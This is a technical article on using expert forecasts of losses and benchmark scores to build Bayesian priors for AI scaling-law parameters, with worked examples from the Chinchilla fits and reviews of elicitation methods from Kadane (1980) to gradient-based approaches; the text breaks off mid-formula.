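# Using expert forecasts of benchmark results to set priors for AI scaling laws

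## Scaling curves, priors and the reason to ask about results

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's error to the computing power, model size or amount of data used in training. AI companies use these curves to decide how large a model to train and to guess how good it will be before they pay to train it. But the training runs of most interest haven't been done yet, and the existing runs leave the curve's parameters uncertain. Bayesian statistics lets an analyst combine the data with other knowledge, expressed as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters that the analyst writes down before using the data at hand. Predictive elicitation gets this prior from experts by asking what results they expect, such as the loss of a run ten times larger or the score on a test, rather than asking about the parameters directly. The analyst then works back from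 their answers to the parameters.

### The two formulas

The simplest law in common use has one input, training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts, on average, the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text it has not seen, so lower is better. E is the loss floor, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. The loss above the floor is called reducible loss. The coefficient A scales the reducible loss by the same factor at every level of compute, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows. With a = 0.18, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.18), or 0.66. Each increase therefore removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, and the curve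 flattens towards E.

A developer also has to choose between a bigger model and more data, and for that the law needs two inputs:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N counts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. (The field usually calls them parameters, which invites confusion with the parameters of the curve.) D counts the tokens of training text. The term A/N^a is the loss due to the model being too small, and B/D^b is the loss due to its having seen too little text. The formula is best known from the Chinchilla study of 2022, for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered results from a published chart of those runs and refitted the curve to 240 of them:

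| Parameter | Role | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss floor | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | size of the model term | 482 | 125 |
| a | how fast the model term falls | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | size of the data term | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| b | how fast the data term falls | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per weight. With those inputs, the model term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.97. The floor makes up more than nine tenths of that total. Doubling the model's size would cut the model term by 21% and leave the data term unchanged, so the total loss would fall by less than 0.02.

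Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer always splits compute between N and D to minimise loss, the second formula reduces to the first with exponent ab/(a + b), which is 0.178 on these estimates. The A in the one-variable law is then different from the A in the table, and its value depends on the unit used for C.

### A prior and what it predicts

A hypothetical example shows how a prior works. A lab has a run with a loss of 2.30, which lies on the curve, and everyone agrees that the floor is 1.80, so the reducible loss is 0.50. The next run will use ten times the compute. Only the exponent is uncertain, and the analyst's prior gives a 25% probability to 0.1, 50% to 0.2 and 25% to 0.3. Measured losses are normally distributed around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The question is whether the new run's loss will be below 2.10.

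| Exponent | Prior | Loss on the curve | Chance of a loss below 2.10 | Posterior if the loss is below 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 2.20 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.12 | 38% | 46.7% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 2.05 | 84% | 51.7% |

The fourth column holds the likelihood, the probability of the result given each value of the parameter. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability and adding the products gives 41%, the probability, before anyone trains the model, that its loss will be below 2.10, averaged over the uncertainty about the exponent. Repeating the sum for every possible loss gives the prior predictive distribution, the spread of results that a model and a prior together imply. If the loss is below 2.10, dividing each product by 41% gives the posterior in the last column. The fast exponent is now more probable than the middle one, and the slow one is nearly ruled out.

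With θ for the parameters and y for the result, Bayes' rule is p(θ|y) = p(y|θ)·p(θ)/p(y), and the prior predictive distribution is p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ)·p(θ) dθ.

Predictive elicitation reverses the calculation. The expert supplies the 41%, and the analyst looks for a prior that would produce it. Many priors would, including one with 53% on an exponent of 0.1 and 47% on 0.3, and another with 94% on 0.2 and 6% on 0.3. An expert with the first prior is divided between slow and fast progress, while an expert with the second is almost sure the exponent is 0.2. The analyst can distinguish these priors by also asking for the chance of a loss below 2.05, which is 17% under the original prior, 23% under the first alternative and 12% under the second.

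This is a small instance of a general difficulty. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in their review of the field, *Prior knowledge elicitation*, that recovering a prior from an expert's predictions means solving an ill-posed integral equation, one that has no stable, unique solution without further assumptions. Analysts usually assume that the prior belongs to a standard family, such as the normal distributions, so that they have to find only a few hyperparameters, such as a mean and a spread. The translation step is the calculation of those hyperparameters from the expert's answers.

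The expert's 41% also combines uncertainty about the exponent with the ordinary scatter of single runs. One remedy in the literature that Mikkola and colleagues survey is to ask about an average of many outcomes, where the scatter largely cancels, and to estimate the scatter separately.

### Benchmark scores

Most people who follow AI, including most forecasters, know a model by its benchmark results rather than its loss, which mainly specialists follow. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

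Such a score cannot follow the loss formula as it stands, because it has a bottom and a top. On a test with four options per question a model that guesses gets 25%, and no model gets more than 100%. Analysts therefore often use an S-shaped function of scale, such as

S(C) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

where g is the score from guessing, m is the point on the compute scale where the climb is half done, and k is its steepness. Suppose, again for illustration, that g is 0.25, m is 25 and k is 2. Then training runs of 10^23, 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations score 26%, 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. The same tenfold increase in compute is worth 8 points at either end and 29 in the middle.

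It is reasonable to expect roughly this shape because questions differ in difficulty. Weak models answer almost none correctly except by luck, and strong models have only the hardest questions left to gain. But the exact shape is a convention. The rise may not be symmetrical, and a benchmark with errors in its answer key has a ceiling below 100%.

Curves of error against scale can start flat too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that a flat stretch may mean either that the curve is close to its floor or that it has not yet begun to fall. On a four-option test, a score of 26% indicates the latter, because guessing would score about 25%. A loss curve has no such reference point, so an expert's opinion about what comes next could be very useful there.

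### Asking about parameters or about results

An analyst who wants a prior on the exponent could ask an expert for one. *Experiences in Elicitation* (Kadane and Wolfson, 1998) distinguishes this approach, structural elicitation, from predictive elicitation, in which the expert judges the outcome at various values of the inputs.

Predictive elicitation was by then two decades old. Winkler, Smiths and Kulkarni (1978), in *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions*, worked on forecasting problems with little data and knowledgeable experts. They asked the experts for distributions of the variable to be forecast, because models and their parameters are hard to think about intuitively. In 1980 Joseph Kadane and colleagues gave the same reason for their method of setting priors in regression, the fitting of lines to data. They wrote of parameters, in a passage that Mikkola and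 colleagues quote, that "even experienced observers have trouble answering questions on their beliefs about them." Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, a paper on a software package for elicitation, list the 1980 method as structural, but predictive is the better label because experts using the method give medians of the outcome.

Eighteen years later, Kadane had qualified this view. According to Mikkola and colleagues, Kadane and Wolfson concluded that whether to ask experts about parameters depends on whether the parameters mean something to them. Economists, for example, are "quite used to thinking parametrically", so questions about elasticities may suit them well. Kadane and Wolfson still saw some agreement among statisticians that experts should judge only observable quantities. In support of this, they added that experts rarely consider how their beliefs about different coefficients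 are related, whereas answers about outcomes carry that information indirectly.

Bockting and Bürkner observe, however, that questions about outcomes often do little to pin down the individual hyperparameters, although experts find them easy to interpret. Questions about parameters constrain the hyperparameters better but are harder to interpret. For example, a forecast of 41% would not show which of the three earlier priors to use, because all three gave that figure.

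### Do scaling researchers think in parameters?

At first sight, scaling researchers look like the economists, because much of their work is about exponents. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (November 2026) still fits them to the Chinchilla runs, and theorists try to derive them from first principles. Exponents also matter in practice, since the ratio b/(a + b) determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. The estimates of Besiroglu and colleagues give a ratio of 0.51, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. A researcher whose job has involved dividing compute between the two probably does have beliefs about exponents.

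Experts are unlikely to have opinions about A or B, because A is the model term's contribution to loss for a network with a single weight, and B is the data term's contribution after one token of training. The floor E is easier to understand, but nobody has ever observed it, and it changes with the text and how the text is tokenized.

Even for exponents, quoting a number is easier than knowing what it implies. The Chinchilla paper rounded its data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens, this rounding increases the data term by about 13%. With the Chinchilla paper's coefficient, the term rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Hardly anyone would notice the rounding in conversation, but anyone who watches training runs would notice a change of that size.

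Kadane and Wolfson's point about linked beliefs applies especially strongly here. Suppose a researcher raises the exponent on model size by one standard error, from 0.348 to 0.368, but still expects the same loss from a 70-billion-weight model. Then A has to rise from 482 to about 794. An analyst who asks about A and the exponent separately, and treats the answers as independent, will get a prior that includes many curves the researcher would reject. Asking about the loss at 70 billion weights avoids this problem because the answer constrains the two parameters together.

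So the economists' argument applies only partly to scaling researchers. It makes sense to ask these researchers about exponents, if only as a check, but the prior as a whole should be based on results they can picture. Mikkola and colleagues favour methods that accept answers about both parameters and results, and such a method seems well suited to scaling laws.

### How far anyone has taken it

No published study seems to have applied the whole method to scaling laws for frontier AI by asking experts about results, translating their answers into a prior over the curve's parameters, and combining that prior with data. A modest search of preprints in December 2026 found none, but it could not have revealed private work inside the labs.

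In the closest earlier work, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) fitted Bayesian scaling laws to models trained on molecules and set priors directly on A, B, E and the two exponents. They based the prior for the floor on their own experience of getting training runs to work, which is structural expert judgement made without a formal procedure. For each exponent they followed Hoffmann and colleagues and used a uniform prior from 0 to 2. That prior puts half its probability on exponents above 1, which imply that a tenfold larger model removes more than 90% of the model term. This did no harm for molecules, since the fitted exponent on model size was about 1. For language models, the Chinchilla estimate implies a reduction of only 55%, so a researcher who would accept the uniform prior might well object to the forecast it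 implies.

Lee and colleagues also use priors on scaling curves. They designed these priors themselves, without consulting experts, so that simulated curves would resemble real ones.

The gap is less surprising given that formal elicitation of priors is rare in statistical practice generally, as Mikkola and colleagues report. They blame methods that work only for particular models, a lack of convenient software and the absence of a well-known success that would make people want to try it. In their table of methods based on observable quantities, 27 were built for a specific type of model and one was general. The best-studied type is regression, where the curve is a straight line.

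## Answers about a straight line: the 1980 regression method

An analyst who knows the floor of a scaling law can turn the law into a straight line. Subtracting E from the loss leaves the reducible loss, R, and taking logarithms of R = A·C^(−a) gives

log₁₀R = log₁₀A − a·log₁₀C

The intercept is log₁₀A and the slope is −a, so any method for setting priors on a line also sets priors on A and a. Kadane, Dickey, Winkler, Smith and Peters published one such method in 1980. The training runs that illustrate it here are hypothetical.

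### From medians to a line

*Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions* (Elfadaly, 2012) describes the method in detail. The method starts from the model y = x'β + ε, where the outcome y is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus normal random noise ε with variance σ². For the scaling law, y is log₁₀R, x is (1, log₁₀C), and the coefficients β are log₁₀A and −a.

The prior is conjugate, so the posterior has the same mathematical form and can be computed with simple formulas. Given the noise variance σ², β has a normal distribution with mean b and some covariance matrix. σ² has its own distribution, with a typical value w and δ degrees of freedom, which reflect how sure the expert is about σ². The hyperparameters are b, the covariance matrix, w and δ.

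To find b, the analyst chooses several settings of the inputs and asks for the median outcome at each, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The analyst then treats the medians as if they were data and fits a line to them by least squares:

b = (X'X)^(−1)X'y

X has one row for each setting, and y lists the medians.

Suppose an expert's median reducible loss is 0.50 at 10^22 operations and 0.316 at 10^24. The expert can answer in ordinary units of loss, because the logarithm of a median is the median of the logarithms. (This does not hold for means.) The logarithms are −0.301 and −0.500. With two settings and two coefficients the line passes through both points, and the formula reduces to

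a = (−0.301 + 0.500) / (24 − 22) = 0.10

The same line gives A ≈ 78.

Least squares only matters once the expert answers for a third setting. The line through the first two points implies a reducible loss of 0.20 at 10^26. If the expert says 0.22 instead, the fitted exponent falls to 0.089, and the fitted line gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.22 at the three settings. The analyst can then ask the expert whether these values are acceptable. Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking for more answers than the prior needs, because a compromise between slightly inconsistent answers probably represents the expert's beliefs better than an exact fit to a few.

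### What one result would imply about another

The medians determine only the centre of the prior, so the expert also gives upper quantiles at each setting to determine its spread. These come from repeated halving. The expert is asked to suppose that the outcome lies above the median, then names the value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, which is the upper quartile. Two more halvings give the 0.9375 quantile.

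The ratio (0.9375 quantile − median) / (upper quartile − median) measures how heavy the tails are. It is 2.27 for a normal distribution and higher for the Student t distributions that the conjugate prior implies for outcomes, so the analyst can estimate δ from it. But Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models*, note that people are poor at judging tails and that Kadane's team often got implausibly extreme values of δ.

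Quartiles are easier to assess, but people still make errors. Garthwaite and Dickey report that meteorologists' 50% intervals for the next day's temperatures were well calibrated, whereas many other assessors gave intervals that were too narrow. But in Garthwaite's experiment with one input and a straight line, the subjects' intervals were too wide. They apparently used the line to improve their medians without realising how much it helped.

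For the scaling example, normal distributions are accurate enough. Suppose the expert's upper quartiles are 0.540 at 10^22 and 0.358 at 10^24. In log₁₀ units, these correspond to standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08. For now, the answers are about the curve itself, without the scatter of single runs. Writing y₁ and y₂ for the values of log₁₀R at the two scales, s₁ and s₂ for their standard deviations and ρ for their correlation, the exponent and its variance are

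a = (y₁ − y₂)/2

Var(a) = (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)/4

Nothing the expert has said so far determines ρ. Depending on its value, the exponent's standard deviation could be anything from 0.015 to 0.065.

Kadane and colleagues obtained this information with hypothetical results. The analyst might ask the expert to imagine that the reducible loss at 10^22 turned out to be 0.561, one standard deviation above the median, and then ask for a new median at 10^24. An expert who stays at 0.316 regards the two results as unrelated. Suppose this expert moves to 0.366, reasoning that whatever made the smaller run worse would probably affect the larger one too. In logarithms, the new median is 0.064 higher, in response to a surprise of 0.05. The ratio of the two is 1.28, and the algebra follows:

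covariance = 1.28 × 0.05² = 0.0032

ρ = 0.0032 / (0.05 × 0.08) = 0.8

Var(a) = (0.0025 + 0.0064 − 0.0064)/4 = 0.000625

The exponent's standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.025. The hypothetical result has to differ from the expert's median, since a result the expert expected would give them no reason to revise their forecast.

With more settings, the analyst adds hypothetical results one at a time, and after each the expert gives new medians and a new upper quartile. The order matters because a covariance matrix has to be positive-definite, meaning that every weighted combination of the outcomes has a positive variance. Someone who guessed a dozen correlations separately could easily break this rule. Kadane's team avoided the problem by building up each variance from two parts. In the example, if the expert's upper quartile at 10^24 after the hypothetical result is 0.394, the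 remaining standard deviation is 0.048. The variance at 10^24 is then 0.048², the part still unexplained, plus 1.28² × 0.05², the part that the smaller run would explain. The total is 0.0064, or 0.08² again. The unexplained part is always positive, so the matrix remains valid at every step. (For Student t distributions the formula has an extra factor, which depends on how surprising the hypothetical results are.)

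The main weakness is that people revise their opinions too little when given hypothetical data, a bias that psychologists call conservatism. If the expert had moved only half as far, to 0.340, and the two standard deviations had stayed at 0.05 and 0.08, the correlation would have been 0.4 and the exponent's standard deviation 0.038. Elfadaly also mentions that asking only for upper quartiles can hide a lopsided opinion. That could matter for training runs, which can go wrong in more ways than they can go unexpectedly well.

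### Separating the curve from the scatter

Like the earlier forecast of 41%, an answer about a single run combines uncertainty about the curve with scatter, and more questions about that run cannot separate the two. Duke University's lecture notes *Elicitation for the conjugate two-parameter normal model* give the algebra for a simple case. If τ² is the variance of the expert's belief about the average outcome and σ² is the noise variance, one outcome has variance τ² + σ², and questions about it can recover only the sum. But the difference between two outcomes at the same setting has variance 2σ², because the unknown average cancels.

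Kadane and colleagues gave the expert a hypothetical result for one of two experiments at the same setting and asked for the median of the other. An expert who thinks there is no noise will expect the same result, while one who thinks the result is all noise will keep their original median. If the distributions are normal, the median should move by a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the difference between the hypothetical result and the original median. Garthwaite and Dickey asked more directly how far apart the two results would typically be.

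Suppose the expert's standard deviation for a single run at 10^22 is 0.054, and the expert thinks that two such runs would differ by a median of 0.02 in log₁₀ units. If the noise in each run is normal with standard deviation σ, the median gap is 0.954σ, so σ is 0.021. The uncertainty about the curve is then √(0.054² − 0.021²), or 0.05, the figure used earlier. If one run comes in above the forecast, the expert should expect the other to be above it by 85% as much.

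For several settings, let V be the covariance matrix of the predicted single outcomes. The analyst subtracts the noise from its diagonal and carries the rest through the least-squares formula:

Cov(β) = (X'X)^(−1)X'(V − σ²I)X(X'X)^(−1)

An analyst who forgot to subtract the noise would get a standard deviation of 0.029 for the exponent instead of 0.025. The error is modest in this example, but it would grow with the scatter. The analyst also has to tell the expert what counts as repeating a run, because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights will have closer results than two runs by different teams using the same compute.

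### Conditional means priors and the cost of independence

Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson proposed a simpler method in 1996, the conditional means prior. For a model with p coefficients, the analyst chooses p settings and asks the expert for a distribution of the mean outcome at each. The noise of single outcomes never enters, because the questions are about averages. The analyst then assumes that the p answers are independent and solves for the coefficients:

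β = X̃^(−1)g(m)

Here m lists the uncertain means, X̃ is the square matrix of settings, and g is the link function, which transforms a mean into a linear function of the inputs.

The method is attractive because it covers a broad family of models, generalized linear models, which includes logistic regression for outcomes such as whether a model solves a problem. For logistic regression, the expert's beliefs can be expressed as imaginary data. If the expert expects a 30% success rate and gives that belief the weight of 20 observations, it enters the prior as 6 successes in 20 attempts.

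For the scaling line, g leaves the mean of log₁₀R unchanged, and the two settings 10^22 and 10^24 are enough. The median exponent is again 0.10. But under independence ρ is zero, so the variance is (0.0025 + 0.0064)/4. The standard deviation is therefore 0.047, almost twice the earlier figure, even though the expert's separate answers about the two scales are the same in both cases.

| Correlation between answers | Standard deviation of the exponent | Standard deviation of log₁₀R at 10^23 | 90% range for reducible loss at 10^26 |
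|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.106 to 0.377 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.114 to 0.349 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.125 to 0.319 |

Independence gives the widest prior on the exponent in the table, but it isn't cautious about the height of the curve. The third column shows that it makes the expert look too certain between the two scales, because errors in the two answers partly cancel when the line averages them. Independence therefore overstates what the expert knows about the curve's height and understates what the expert knows about its slope. It also gives a 1.7% probability to a negative exponent, which would mean that more compute makes models worse. With a correlation of 0.8, that probability is about 1 in 30,000.

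Bedrick and colleagues pointed out that coefficients can be dependent when the answers are independent. Even in the first row of the table, the exponent and log₁₀A have a correlation of 0.999. The method therefore preserves much of the dependence between coefficients that Kadane and Wolfson wanted from questions about outcomes, but it leaves out dependence between the answers.

Bedrick and colleagues advised choosing settings far enough apart for independence to be reasonable. Hosack, in documentation for an elicitation package, adds that when the coefficients have a given normal prior, independence holds only for some choices of settings. For a straight line, it is possible to work out which. Let x* be the value of log₁₀C at which the expert is most certain about the curve, v* the variance there, and s the standard deviation of the slope. The covariance between the answers at x₁ and x₂ is

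v* + s²(x₁ − x*)(x₂ − x*)

If both settings lie on the same side of x*, both terms are positive, and so is the correlation. The answers can therefore be independent only if the settings lie on opposite sides. The expert with a correlation of 0.8 is most certain at about 10^21.4 operations. For that expert, the answer at 10^22 would be independent of the answer at about 10^15, which is roughly the number of operations one modern AI chip performs in a second. Pairs such as 10^19.5 and 10^23.4 are more practical, but the analyst needs to know the covariance to find them.

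Forecasts of frontier runs are an especially bad case for the assumption. Experts are likely to be most certain about scales at which they have seen results, and the scales of interest are all larger. Mikkola and colleagues count this method among those whose independence assumption is troublesome, and for scaling laws it seems wrong by default. The analyst has to elicit the dependence between one expert's answers. (Dependence between different experts is a separate problem.)

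### Asking where the expert is most certain

As an alternative to hypothetical results, Garthwaite and Dickey asked experts to choose a setting themselves, to limit the effect of conservatism. The expert has to predict the result of an experiment, will get a larger reward for a more accurate prediction, and may decide where to run it. The expert's choice reveals x*. The computer then picks another setting, between a quarter and a half of the practical range away from x*, and the expert gives quartiles for the average outcome at both settings.

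This is enough for the scaling line, because the height of the line at x* is uncorrelated with its slope. Suppose the expert chooses 10^21.44 and has a standard deviation of 0.048 there and 0.08 at 10^24, which is 2.56 powers of ten away. Then

s = √(0.08² − 0.048²) / 2.56 = 0.064 / 2.56 = 0.025

The answer matches the one from the hypothetical result, as a consistent expert's should. An analyst could ask both kinds of question and compare the answers. If the hypothetical result gave 0.038 and the choice of scale gave 0.025, the analyst would suspect that the expert had revised too little in response to the hypothetical result.

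Garthwaite and Dickey developed the method for industrial chemists, and they report that experts in their experiments could do the task. The method does not allow inputs that are functions of one another, such as a variable and its square, or inputs that take only discrete values. Log compute on its own meets both conditions. Adding a term for the type of model architecture, which is discrete, would make the method harder to use.

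### When the floor is unknown

All these calculations start by subtracting E from the loss. If E is uncertain, the analyst cannot compute the logarithms in y, and the least-squares formula has nothing to work on. The expert in the example would actually have given total losses of 2.30 and 2.116, and the analyst would have subtracted 1.80 from each. Other floors fit the same two answers equally well:

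| Assumed floor | Exponent | Implied loss at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.080 | 1.99 |
| 1.80 | 0.100 | 2.00 |
| 1.90 | 0.134 | 2.02 |
| 2.00 | 0.206 | 2.04 |

The exponent varies by a factor of 2.6, but the loss at 10^26 changes by only about 0.06. This change is much smaller than the expert's uncertainty about that run, so asking the expert to predict its loss does little to determine the floor.

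With a floor of 1.80, the earlier third answer, a reducible loss of 0.22 at 10^26, looked like a small inconsistency, and least squares smoothed it out, giving an exponent of 0.089. But the three total losses, 2.30, 2.116 and 2.02, lie exactly on a curve with a floor of 1.915 and an exponent of 0.14. The expert may have been slightly careless or may believe in a higher floor, and a difference of 0.01 in the answers is too small to tell which. Mikkola and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with complex models, in which different combinations of parameters can lead to similar predictions.

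The analyst can keep the straight line by calculating a separate prior on A and a for each of several possible floors, then averaging these priors, weighted by the probability of each floor. The expert would still have to supply those probabilities, either directly or through forecasts at scales large enough for the curves to separate. The average would no longer be a conjugate prior, but this matters less than it did in 1980. Hahn argues in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC* that people used conjugate priors mainly because they made calculation easier, and that simulation has made the restriction unnecessary. Simulation also lets the analyst drop the straight line, put a joint prior on all three parameters and adjust it until the losses it predicts match the expert's answers.

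## Answers about a curved model: translation by simulation

When the floor is unknown, no simple formula converts an expert's answers into a prior, but a computer can easily simulate results from any prior by drawing parameter values, calculating the losses they imply and adding the scatter of single runs. Statisticians have automated the search for a prior whose simulated results match the expert's answers, for models of almost any shape. Their methods differ mainly in how they measure the match and in what they do when several priors match equally well.

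### An equation with too many solutions

In the equation for the prior predictive distribution, the unknown is now the prior p(θ):

p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ)·p(θ) dθ

The expert supplies p(y), usually as a few quantiles, and the model defines p(y|θ). The equation is ill-posed because the integral smooths the prior, so very different priors can lead to almost the same predictions.

The expert in the straight-line example had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the height of the curve at 10^22 operations, in log₁₀ units, and 0.021 for the scatter of single runs. A normal prior for the height is a smooth hump. Suppose the analyst adds waves to it, so that the density swings 50% above and below the hump every 0.04 units. The scatter multiplies the depth of the waves by

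exp(−2π²v/w²) ≈ 0.01

where w is the wavelength, 0.04, and v is 0.05² × 0.021² / (0.05² + 0.021²), or 0.000375. The 50% waves in the prior become 0.5% waves in the predictions. No expert can state probabilities that precisely, so the answers cannot distinguish the smooth prior from the wavy one. In reverse, an error of 0.5% in the answers could put 50% waves into the prior.

Manderson and Goudie (2023) point out in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors* that an outcome typically has fewer dimensions than the parameters behind it. So several pairs of floor and exponent could fit the same answers about a scaling law, even without any scatter.

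Assuming a parametric family removes the waves, because a normal prior, for example, has no room for them. Alternatively, the analyst can leave the shape of the prior open and penalise roughness, choosing the p(θ) that minimises

(mismatch with the answers) + μ·∫ p″(θ)² dθ

The second derivative p″ is large for a wavy density, and μ sets how much mismatch the analyst will accept for a smoother prior. Either remedy adds an assumption that the expert never stated. A family can also be too flexible to give a single answer, as when forecasts of single runs determine only the sum of the noise variance and the prior variance.

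### Stated probabilities as noisy data

People do not state probabilities exactly, and Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, built their method around this. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into n ranges, such as losses below 2.05, losses from 2.05 to 2.10 and so on, and the expert gives a probability for each. For any hyperparameters λ, the model and prior together imply probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ for the same ranges. The method treats the stated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ as a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its density is

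f(p) = Γ(α) · ∏ pᵢ^(αPᵢ − 1) / Γ(αPᵢ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The computer looks for the λ and α that make this density as high as possible. When the expert answers at several settings, such as several scales of compute, it multiplies the densities together.

Each stated probability has Pᵢ as its mean and √(Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)/(α + 1)) as its standard deviation, so α measures how closely the best prior in the family reproduces the answers. With an α of 100, a stated probability would typically be about 4 percentage points away from an implied 25%. Approximately,

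α ≈ (n − 1) / (2·KL)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the implied and stated probabilities. A low α warns the analyst that the model or the prior family does not fit the expert's beliefs. The best λ is unique only if different hyperparameters always imply different probabilities.

Hartmann and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover a prior they already knew. They chose a mixture of two normal distributions, generated noisy probabilities from it and ran the search. Six hyperparameters converged to their true values when the search used about ten ranges. The noise variance was presumably not one of them, since it enters the predictions only in sums with the prior variances. They then tried priors on two to six coefficients of a model for yes-or-no outcomes, and report accurate recovery for up to five or six coefficients from about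 15 settings of the inputs. But 15 settings of a yes-or-no outcome give only 15 probabilities, and the priors on five and six coefficients have 20 and 27 hyperparameters, so the answers alone cannot have determined those priors.

In a small trial with people, five doctoral students in computer science read a paragraph of background that included typical heights, then gave five quantiles for the heights of boys at birth and at 2.5, 10 and 17.5 years. The model was a curve of height against age with parameters such as adult height, height at the adolescent growth spurt and two growth-rate constants. The students also gave quantiles for the parameters directly. The table compares the means of the resulting priors, in centimetres, with a published fit to real data, which gave 174.6 for adult height and 162.9 for height at the growth spurt.

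| Student | Adult height, from predictions | Adult height, asked directly | Height at spurt, from predictions | Height at spurt, asked directly | α, from predictions | α, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174.5 | 176.2 | 162.8 | 129.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 191.7 | 172.7 | 153.7 | 129.1 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 177.1 | 174.6 | 148.8 | 78.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 174.5 | 50.5 | 162.8 | 129.1 | 17.1 | 1.2 |
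| 5 | 174.4 | 159.7 | 162.6 | 121.8 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

Predictions worked better than direct answers for height at the growth spurt in all five cases. Results for adult height, which everyone understands, were mixed: two students did better when asked directly, but a third apparently gave the length of a newborn. Direct answers were closer to the published value for the faster of the two growth-rate constants in four of the five cases. All five students said they were more comfortable with questions about heights and more confident in the resulting priors.

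α is higher for the priors based on predictions, partly because the method chose those priors to fit the students' stated probabilities. Even so, the values are low. With α between 6.9 and 17.1, an implied probability of 25% would typically differ from the stated one by 10 to 15 points. Manderson and Goudie later simulated growth curves from the five published priors and judged all of them implausible in both shape and width. They also doubted that the priors reflected what the students had said, but Hartmann and colleagues did not publish the answers that would settle this. One question may have made the fit harder, because it asked about newborns and the growth model is meant for ages two and over.

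### Choosing the widest prior that fits

Manderson and Goudie start from a full distribution for the outcome at each setting, which the analyst fits to the expert's quantiles. Let T be the cumulative distribution that represents the expert's answers, and F the one implied by the hyperparameters λ. With J settings x₁, …, x_J, the gap between them is

G(λ) = (1/J) Σⱼ ∫ (F(y|λ, xⱼ) − T(y|xⱼ))² dT(y|xⱼ)

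An alternative version divides the squared difference by T(1 − T), which gives more weight to the tails.

Many values of λ can make G almost equally small. The second criterion is a preference for wide priors, measured by the average log standard deviation of the Q parameters:

W(λ) = (1/Q) Σ log SD(θ_q)

The method minimises log G(λ) − κ·W(λ), where κ sets the importance of width. A random search first looks for a small G. A second search then collects the priors for which no alternative is both closer to the answers and wider. The analyst can try many values of κ on this collection without repeating the search. Manderson and Goudie suggest a value that avoids both extremes and gives similar results when the procedure is run again.

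Preferring a wide prior is sensibly cautious when the expert has said nothing to justify a narrower one. But which prior is widest depends on how the analyst writes the model. The widest prior on an exponent need not be the widest prior on the fraction of reducible loss that a tenfold increase in compute removes, even though each quantity determines the other.

Manderson and Goudie set the targets themselves in three examples, instead of asking experts, and repeated each search to see whether the results agreed. The first example was a model of patient survival in which 5% of patients are cured. Every run matched the target closely, but without the second criterion the search produced priors that put almost all the probability on patients' characteristics having no effect. The second criterion widened these priors but did not make the solution unique.

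The second example tested three families of prior against 16 targets for R², the share of variation that a regression explains, with ten runs for each combination. The normal family's main hyperparameter was consistent from run to run, but the family fitted the targets badly. The most flexible family usually fitted best and had the least consistent hyperparameters. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that a prior expresses the expert's beliefs. The hyperparameters for the noise variance varied between runs in almost every case, even when the fit was excellent. Manderson and Goudie recommend fixing the prior for the noise using knowledge of how the measurements are made.

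The third example used the growth curve again, with 30 runs and targets at ages 2, 8, 13 and 18. No run matched the targets at all four ages, and the fit was worst at age 2, where the target was much narrower than the others. The curve seems too rigid to allow near certainty at one age and much less certainty at another. The runs also produced two distinct priors for height at the growth spurt that fitted about equally well.

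### Gradient descent and flexible priors

Random searches become slow as the number of hyperparameters grows. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, use gradient descent instead, the method that also trains neural networks. The program draws parameters from the current prior, simulates outcomes, calculates the summaries that the expert gave (such as quantiles) and adds up the weighted discrepancies:

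M(λ) = Σ wₘ·dₘ(simulated summary, expert's summary)

It then changes the hyperparameters in the direction that reduces M fastest, with a step size δ:

λ_new = λ − δ·∇M(λ)

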